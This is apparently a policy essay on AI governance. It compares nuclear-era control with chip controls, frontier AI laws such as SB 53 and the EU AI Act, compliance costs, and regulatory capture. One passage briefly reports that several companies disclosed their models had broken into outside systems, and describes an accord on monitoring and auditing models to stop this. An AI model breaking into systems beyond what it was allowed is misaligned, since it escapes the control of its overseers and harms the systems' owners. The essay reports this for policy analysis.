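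The argument that the bomb shifted power from Congress to the president is convincing for the decision to use nuclear weapons, since a president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent and Congress has never passed a law to prevent it. It is much harder to show that the bomb caused the general decline of Congress, because the Cold War began at almost the same time and Congress gave up some of its power voluntarily.

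The bomb was of little use for governing at home. A president couldn't use it to read citizens' letters, run a ministry or arrest an opponent. During the Vietnam War, presidents with thousands of nuclear warheads still needed young men to fight, and many young men refused. AI could do the work of censors, clerks and soldiers. The people who checked the Atomic Energy Commission and the president did work that the bomb couldn't do, so American democracy's survival under a nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that it would survive an AI monopoly.

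### International control and its privileged members

The United States also offered, on certain conditions, to give up its monopoly to an international body. The idea came from a March 1946 report by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The group thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could run a legal uranium plant and secretly divert its output. If an international authority owned all such plants, the discovery of any nationally owned plant would be a clear warning. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

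Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the system was working.

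The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then settle the controls. It also refused to give up its veto. Baruch's plan would have sent foreign inspectors into Soviet territory while the United States still had the only bombs, and most of the countries voting on punishment would have been American allies. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm with no means of checking whether anyone else was building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch's terms ruined a real chance of agreement. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme, so he might have rejected any plan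 that would have stopped it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, was less ambitious. It recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, those members keep the right to civilian nuclear power, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

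President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there were nine in 2025. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, though American security guarantees and the difficulty of making a bomb also discouraged countries from trying. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

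But the NPT also entrenched the power of the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. It set no deadline for them to disarm, and any one of them can block an amendment. The same five are the permanent members of the Security Council, where each can veto the response to a country that breaks the rules. The Council can therefore punish a country that tries to build nuclear weapons, but neither it nor the treaty can force the five to give up theirs.

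### Are chips like uranium?

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants to use parts of this system for AI. He compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both depend on a scarce physical input that governments can monitor. AI chips may be easier to control. He notes that each item that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need as much electricity as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for far longer, so a country that loses access to new chips soon falls behind.

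The comparison is much weaker once training is finished. IAEA inspectors can measure the nuclear material entering and leaving a plant and look for a shortfall. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. Chip controls can limit who trains the next model, but they can't recover a stolen copy.

More efficient training methods could also defeat the controls. Belfield would apply stricter rules to training runs above about 10²⁶ operations and raise that threshold over time. Even at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take little more than a hundredth of that in four years. Belfield accepts that major advances of this kind would weaken the case for his proposals. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material.

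Nuclear technology began in government hands. In 1946 the state already owned the bombs, the main plants and the secrets, so Congress mostly had to decide which officials would control them. Private companies, by contrast, built frontier AI and already sell it to the public. Belfield estimates that buying these companies would cost trillions of dollars and expects strong legal and political opposition to taking them without payment. A state monopoly on AI would therefore be harder to create, but it could give officials something the Atomic Energy Commission never had, control of a technology already used in offices and homes.

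### Four institutions and one decision-maker

Belfield's plan has four parts, which governments could build up over years or decades.

| Institution | What it would do | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| National AI regulation | Require notice of large training runs, and perhaps later permission to train or release a model | Each country's regulator |
| International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA | Set safety standards, check compliance and share benefits | Member governments, probably without China at first |
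| Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT | Deny advanced chips to countries that fail the agency's checks | Countries that control the chip supply |
| Allied public-private partnership | Train frontier models in a joint project | Mainly the US government |

The first two proposals would leave several governments and companies with power of their own. A related proposal, for an International AI Organisation, would certify countries and leave each to police its own developers, as international aviation rules do. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres directly, which would make it harder for a government to hide its own project. But inspections might come too late, since the IAEA had existed for about 13 years before countries agreed on its model for inspections.

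The agency would get its strength from the chip agreement, so the countries with the main suppliers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would control it in practice. Belfield acknowledges that critics could accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of creating "an unfair divide" between countries. The agreement could also make some countries more dependent on others than the NPT did. One of his suggestions is a chip that slows down or stops unless another party keeps sending it an encrypted approval. Whoever sent the approvals could switch off a country's AI over a trade dispute as easily as over a safety violation.

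The partnership would concentrate power the most. It would build its data centres in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. If it went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to it first, or even exclusively, and private developers would have to join it or build smaller models. Belfield describes this as "an additional concentration: from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He counters that rising costs are already reducing the number of developers. That argument has weakened since 2024, because by the end of 2025 five developers had broadly comparable amounts of compute.

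Belfield's main safeguard is that the allies could object or leave. He ranks an allied project above a private or national one on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, since a president would find it harder to hide a dangerous plan from several governments. But he expects the United States to inform or consult its allies without giving them a vote, because voting could lead to deadlock. An ally that withdrew would also leave behind the data centres it had helped pay for. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold equipment or chips, but Taiwan depends on American protection against China. Belfield also calls for oversight by Congress and the courts, which the AEC had too.

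Belfield suggests making smuggled chips useless through multiparty control, in which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. The partnership could use the same mechanism to give each ally a veto over new models, rather than only a right to be consulted. The veto wouldn't cover how a model is used after training unless the chips running it needed the same approvals.

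### The Manchester Compact

Britain asked for much less in its November 2026 proposal. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to act as an "honest broker" for an agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, listed in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept out of the reach of "bad actors".

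The announcement named no body to enforce these principles and no penalty for ignoring them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The institute itself said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An independent expert could therefore approve a company's precautions without knowing whether they would work on a more powerful model.

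The compact would give officials little new power, so it is much less dangerous than a joint project. Disclosure and outside checks would also help the public question company leaders, as published safety reports eventually helped people question the AEC. But Burnham's domestic plans partly repeat the AEC's mistake, because the new cabinet committee he announced, with himself as chair, is meant both to "unlock the opportunities of AI" and to manage its risks.

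None of the four principles limits what a government may do with AI. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose citizens can't vote their rulers out. The first principle is that AI "does what we want", but it doesn't define "we". A robot army that obeyed a president's order to clear protesters from the streets would be under human control.

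## Do safety rules protect the largest companies from competition?

Belfield's plan and Burnham's compact would both have AI developers report risks and submit to outside checks, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. In early 2024, Chakravorti warned in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* that new rules might add to the market power of the companies that governments were trying to restrain. Rules in other industries have sometimes had this effect. Whether AI rules have the same effect depends mainly on which companies they exempt and whether developers must wait for permission before selling.

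### How a compliance cost favours large companies

Compliance costs include the staff, tests, paperwork and delay needed to meet a rule. Some grow with the company, but many are fixed, because a lawyer has to read the same statute for a client with ten customers as for one with ten million. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. The start-up would close or never open, leaving the large company with one fewer potential competitor.

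Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies. If the rule applies only above $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing, but a company that has just reached $500 million has a reason to stop growing. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, growing to $530 million would earn it $6 million more but trigger the $10 million cost. It would need to reach $550 million to break even. A company that expects to fall short of that might turn customers away, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department.

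This trap matters most for companies that grow slowly. A company whose revenue triples every year would go from $500 million to $550 million in about a month, and successful AI developers have been growing roughly that fast.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, looked for both effects across the American economy. They used a government survey of what about 1.2 million workplaces paid workers in each occupation from 2002 to 2014. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then calculated the share of each company's wage bill spent on regulatory tasks. The average share was 1.34 per cent on their narrowest definition and 3.33 per cent on a broad one that includes tax compliance.

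The share spent on compliance rises with a company's size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Companies of about that size spend a share 47 per cent larger than the smallest companies do and 18 per cent larger than the largest do. The smallest companies therefore have the lightest burden, and the largest spend a share about 25 per cent larger than theirs. Exemptions for small businesses seem to explain the rise, and fixed costs seem to explain the fall, since large companies can hand the work to specialists. The study found no evidence that differences in enforcement played a role.

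So regulation doesn't generally burden the smallest companies most. But the burden can still reduce competition, because a company with 500 employees is usually closer to challenging the market leaders than one with five. The study also leaves out companies that never opened and the one-time cost of learning the rules. Of the earlier studies it cites, one linked air-quality rules to a large fall in new factories in New York State between 1980 and 1990, and another found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had large negative effects on small drug companies.

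### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies may use personal data, became enforceable on 25 May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines what websites did after that date. Most websites depend on outside technology vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or connect to social media, and these vendors often collect personal data.

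The researchers took the 2,000 most visited websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. Many sites were on several lists, which left 27,303 that they could examine. An automated browser, set up to look like a visitor in France, scanned the home pages 14 times between late May and early December and recorded which vendors each page contacted.

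In the week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors per website fell 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of the drop came at the deadline, so other causes are unlikely. Websites were more likely to keep the big vendors, and concentration in the vendor market, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

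Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors because they offered a better product or seemed legally safer, though the GDPR did not require anyone to prefer Google. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a consent tool, so website owners seem to have made the choice rather than their visitors.

By the end of 2018 the average website had about as many vendors as before, and concentration across the market had returned to its starting level. Advertising was the exception. Its concentration index rose from 348 to 436 within a week and was still 6.3 per cent above its starting level at the end of the year.

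These index values are far below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, partly because websites use many vendors at once. In the narrower market for counting visitors, which Google Analytics dominates, the index was already at 4,116 and rose by 239 points in the first week. American authorities presume that a merger is unlawful if it causes an increase that large in a market that concentrated.

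The study has no control group, because the GDPR affected websites around the world, and it has only one scan from before the deadline. It counts connections between websites and vendors, so it can't show what happened to prices. It is also unclear whether the rebound occurred because the market recovered from a shock or because websites noticed that nobody was punishing them, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The effect lasted longest in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, and this fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a strictly enforced rule could favour large companies for longer than the GDPR did.

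The study's lesson for AI is that a rule can help a large supplier even if complying costs the supplier nothing, because cautious customers think a famous name is safer. A bank choosing between OpenAI and an unknown start-up could easily reason the same way. The study is much weaker evidence about laws aimed at frontier developers, because the GDPR applied to almost every business with a European website, while a frontier law may cover fewer than a dozen companies. The study also shows which existing vendors lost business, but not whether anyone gave up on founding a new one.

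### Where California and Europe set their thresholds

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny, but the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and only SB 53 also has a revenue test.

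| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $500 million a year | None |
| Duties below the full ones | A basic public report and notice of serious incidents | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
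| Who can change the compute threshold | The state legislature | The European Commission |

Developers cannot easily avoid SB 53's thresholds by reorganising, because the law counts the compute used to refine a model as well as to train it, and includes the revenue of companies under the same control (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. These duties cost little to meet, and they are weakly enforced for smaller developers because the law's fines apply only to those above the revenue threshold.

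The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. This flexibility makes the law harder to evade, but it also gives officials more discretion over individual companies than SB 53 does.

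The EU's fines can take a larger share of turnover from smaller developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover (3 per cent) and €15 million for one with €100 million (15 per cent).

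The AI Act has been taking effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. The law firm Cooley notes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, by 16 months. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and the rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

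The same amendment gives growing companies more help. Special treatment used to end once a company outgrew the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which has a limit of 250 employees. The Commission wanted to prevent a "cliff-edge effect", in which costs jump at that point, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Companies with up to about 750 employees can now use a simplified template for technical documents and simpler quality controls, and officials must consider their size when setting fines. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

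This raises the company size at which relief abruptly ends but keeps the cutoff, and most of the relief is for makers of high-risk applications. Headcount is also a poor guide to power in AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may all count as relatively small by that measure, and that DeepSeek built highly influential models as a small company.

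### Compliance costs and training costs

The most common estimates of the AI Act's costs are for high-risk applications, not frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites upper estimates of €400,000 for an AI system, or 17 per cent on top of its development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 per cent to research from 2021, before the draft law had any rules for general-purpose models. A start-up that sells hiring software would find €400,000 a serious expense, but it isn't competing with OpenAI to build frontier models.

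Training a frontier model costs far more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a training programme for a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, with projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. If a programme costs $500 million, €400,000 is less than 0.1 per cent of it.

Meeting the frontier rules will cost more than that, because a developer needs people who can test for dangerous abilities and chips to run the tests. Suppose the total is $30 million a year. That would add 6 per cent to a newcomer's $500 million programme, but it would be less than 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. The cost would hurt the newcomer more, but investors willing to risk $500 million on it would probably risk $530 million.

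Belfield argues that compliance would be a small part of the cost of development, and that organisations with more compute tend to be better able to handle regulation.

Differences between laws could raise compliance costs, since a developer may have to prepare separate documents for California, New York, Illinois and the EU. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, so that a developer has to meet only one.

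### Permission before release

All these figures are for rules that let developers release a model when they like, as long as they publish the required documents. SB 53 works this way, and a developer can publish its report on the day of release. Under an approval rule, the developer has to convince a regulator before releasing the model.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how approval could work for frontier AI, borrowing mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Any developer planning to train a model above a large compute threshold would first apply for permission, giving a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of security measures. While the regulator monitored training, it and the developer would draw up a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments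 and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue.

The case for requiring approval is that a company may not look for dangers unless it has to. In 1937 an American drug company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A duty to publish existing test results would not have helped, because the company had no toxicity tests to publish.

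Aviation provides more recent support. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA's process for the safety of American commercial flights, on which only two people died after 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. This record somewhat overstates how well certification works, because the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

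Approval could also restrain the largest companies in a way that disclosure can't. Under the proposal, the regulator could stop a leading developer from training a model that would put it far ahead, before anyone inside the company had exclusive access to it. Approval would therefore pass the company test for leading developers.

But a waiting period hurts newcomers much more than paperwork does. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million a month on researchers and rented chips, and approval takes six months. It spends $300 million before its first sale, ten times the annual compliance cost in the earlier example. An established developer also has to wait, but it can keep selling the model it released last year. Open-weight developers might never get approval, because they can't enforce continuing safety measures on copies that others have downloaded.

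Approval also needs tests that work. A chemist can establish whether a medicine contains antifreeze, but nobody has a complete list of experiments that would prove an AI model safe. The main unsolved problems in *Certified Safe* include the list of requirements, the reliability of the experiments, and the risk that a compute threshold would cover harmless models. Until researchers solve these problems, officials would have to use their own judgement, and a government could delay a model for political reasons while claiming to have safety concerns. Under the government test, that makes approval much more dangerous than disclosure.

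The EU's system is somewhere in between. Developers don't generally need permission to release a model, but the Commission can examine one and restrict its sale. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. A team of that size may be able to investigate a few suspicious models. But if every frontier model needed its approval, a queue would soon form, and the officials who managed it would decide which company could sell first.

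Disclosure has its own weakness, because a company can produce excellent documents and still do little about the danger. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, an AI supplier chooses how open to be with inspectors and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its customer then chooses how closely to monitor the product, and a regulator can punish the supplier only if evidence of harm emerges. A customer who can't easily switch to another supplier gains little from finding problems, so it doesn't look very hard. The supplier meets the minimum standard for openness and spends less on prevention than would be best for society.

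In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the supplier does nothing. It falls to 37 per cent when switching supplier is very costly for the customer, and to 27 per cent when switching is easier. Adding independent audits that the supplier can't block reduces it to zero. These numbers are assumptions, so they don't predict how well real audits would work. But the reasoning suggests that outside audits could fix much of what is wrong with disclosure without giving officials a veto, and that making it easier to switch can improve both safety and competition.

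### Do frontier rules affect companies that could become rivals?

Supporters of frontier AI rules can argue that the rules don't shut out competitors, because any company that can afford to build a frontier model can also afford to comply. This is a strong defence of SB 53 as it stands, because the law's full duties start at $500 million in revenue and mostly consist of writing, publishing and following a safety plan.

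Whether safety rules protect the largest companies depends partly on what the rules require. Newcomers such as Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, have come close to the leaders on smaller budgets. A company like that could afford to publish a safety report, but a six-month wait for approval might ruin it.

Fixed compute thresholds also become less expensive to reach as the price of compute falls. In training, one Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, and reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ costs ten times as much. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, these figures will fall to about $3.5 million and $35 million in five years. They leave out staff and failed experiments, but they suggest that the EU's strictest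 duties could eventually apply to quite ordinary companies if nobody raises the threshold.

Raising the compute threshold creates the opposite problem, because better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates for this reason, and advises lawmakers not to use compute alone. It also notes that compute is a poor guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how many people use a model. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. The European Commission can change its threshold more quickly and with fewer checks.

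SB 53's revenue threshold protects small developers as its compute threshold becomes outdated. But a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it had sold anything. Its leaders might then control one of the world's most capable systems while having to publish only a basic report. The legislature acknowledged a related problem in the law, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

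Even if a rule exempts small developers, it can impose costs on small companies that build products with other developers' models. Under the AI Act, a two-person company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, whoever built the underlying model. To comply, it needs technical information from the model's developer, which the Act requires the developer to supply. If the developer doesn't, the company can complain to the AI Office, which gives it some leverage over a much larger company. SB 53 is less demanding for companies that adapt someone else's model. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that the company itself has used, so a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't trigger any duties.

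Customers can still favour large developers, as websites favoured Google after the GDPR. A hospital's lawyers may prefer a model that comes with a long risk assessment and a well-known auditor's name. A small developer may then have to pay for an assessment to win the contract, even though SB 53 doesn't require it to publish one.

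## Do the regulated companies end up writing the rules?

Small details, such as the revenue at which a rule's duties begin or the qualifications an auditor needs, can determine whether the rule protects the largest AI companies. The companies know more about these details than anyone else and have more money at stake. In 2026, AI developers signed a safety accord at the White House, circulated a draft law in Congress and proposed limits on one another's models. Each step raised the question of regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated and away from the public's.

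### How capture works

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and that the state runs it mainly for their benefit. A government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, so companies will try to obtain these favours as they would anything else of value.

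The public usually loses contests with companies over regulation because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread over many people. Suppose a rule makes 200 million customers each pay $2 more a year, and five AI companies split the money equally. Each company gains $80 million a year, so it could sensibly spend $10 million to get the rule. For a customer, saving $2 isn't worth the time it would take to find out that the rule exists.

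Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser in states where many farms used trucks, and stricter in states where railways carried goods over short distances and so competed with trucks.

His account is mostly about votes and money. Officials also depend on companies for knowledge, which later scholars treat as another route to capture. In AI, an official who wants to know how dangerous an unreleased model is may have to ask the company that built it.

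A company's influence on a law does not prove capture, since a rule can benefit both the company and the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move.

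### Did the railways want to be regulated?

Railways were the first American industry with a federal regulator, and historians still disagree about who wanted it. In the 1880s, several lines competed for traffic between large cities, while many small towns had only one. Railways cut prices on the competitive routes and often charged farmers more for shorter journeys. They also formed pools, which were agreements to divide traffic and keep prices up, but these kept collapsing because members secretly cut their prices. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required fair, published prices, restricted higher charges for shorter journeys, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).

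The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways were the most important supporters of federal regulation, because they wanted the government to end the price wars that their pools couldn't. Some of his best evidence comes from after 1887. The railways supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which punished the secret discounts that large customers had been extracting from them. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the ICC's abolition. He wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things" as it aged.

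But the 1887 Act banned pools, which many railways wanted Congress to legalise. The railways then fought the ICC in court, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set prices. Congress gave it that power in 1906 despite strong opposition from railways, and in 1911 the commission refused them large price increases. The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that such refusals deprived the railways of investment. Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast (1989) studied how Congress passed the 1887 Act and concluded that the law was a bargain among several interests, including customers who shipped goods short distances.

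The evidence of capture is stronger for later decades. In 1935 Congress put trucking under the ICC, with the railways' support. The commission, which had been created to restrain the railways, then protected them from a newer technology by restricting the entry of new trucking companies until 1980. Kolko probably overstated the railways' part in the original law, but Olney's prediction was good. An AI regulator could change in the same way, whoever wrote its founding statute.

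### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. Seven thought officials deferred to the industry because of its high status, and seven mentioned its influence on the media.

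The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. Strict rules that shut out newcomers are a different danger, though one company could seek both. The interviews record what experts believed in 2024, and the counts measure how many of them mentioned a channel, not how much that channel changed any law.

AI companies' agenda-setting was easy to see in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a complete blueprint for federal AI law on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic published its own framework that month. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as an attempt to set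 the terms of a debate that was moving quickly without the company.

State laws show a similar pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law may change little at first, but it stops a company from quietly dropping a precaution when a rival gets ahead. Its similarity to industry practice therefore isn't enough to show regulatory capture.

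Companies have also begun to spend much more on politics. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic the year before. Meta, which has many interests in Washington besides AI, spent about $26 million. These sums are small for the companies. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 25 minutes.

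Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national framework to replace differing state laws. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics in 2026. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with President Trump.

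Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. The simplest version of Stigler's theory therefore fits AI poorly, because it treats an industry as having one common interest. Rival donors can expose flaws in each other's claims, but voters may still find that AI money has backed both candidates.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Stigler would expect these views to have little effect, since few people choose a candidate on this issue alone.

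### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced its main response to disclosures by several companies that their models had broken into outside systems. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The text is one page long, with the signatures on a separate page.

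The accord calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and tries to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

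None of this is legally required. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

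An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and the company being audited will write those standards itself. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is a good one because a regulated company can choose its auditor, write the standards and receive the report.

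The accord does little to reduce the companies' power, because their leaders keep every important decision and outsiders gain no right to see the results. It gives officials no formal powers, but a president who controls export licences and government contracts can put pressure on a company without a statute, and a court can't review an informal understanding as it could an order. The accord is the kind of weak regulation the experts feared, especially if Congress treats it as a reason not to legislate. It is harder to show that the companies caused this outcome, because Trump already opposed new AI safety rules.

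### The FRONTIER Act

Congress was considering a much stricter bill, which would replace some state laws with federal ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated over it for months. According to LawAI, Obernolte had long looked for a Democratic partner, and Trahan joined because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In June they published a 269-page draft. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

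After public comment, they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July. LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has three tiers of requirements. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model and disclose serious incidents. A company that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must follow a published safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough.

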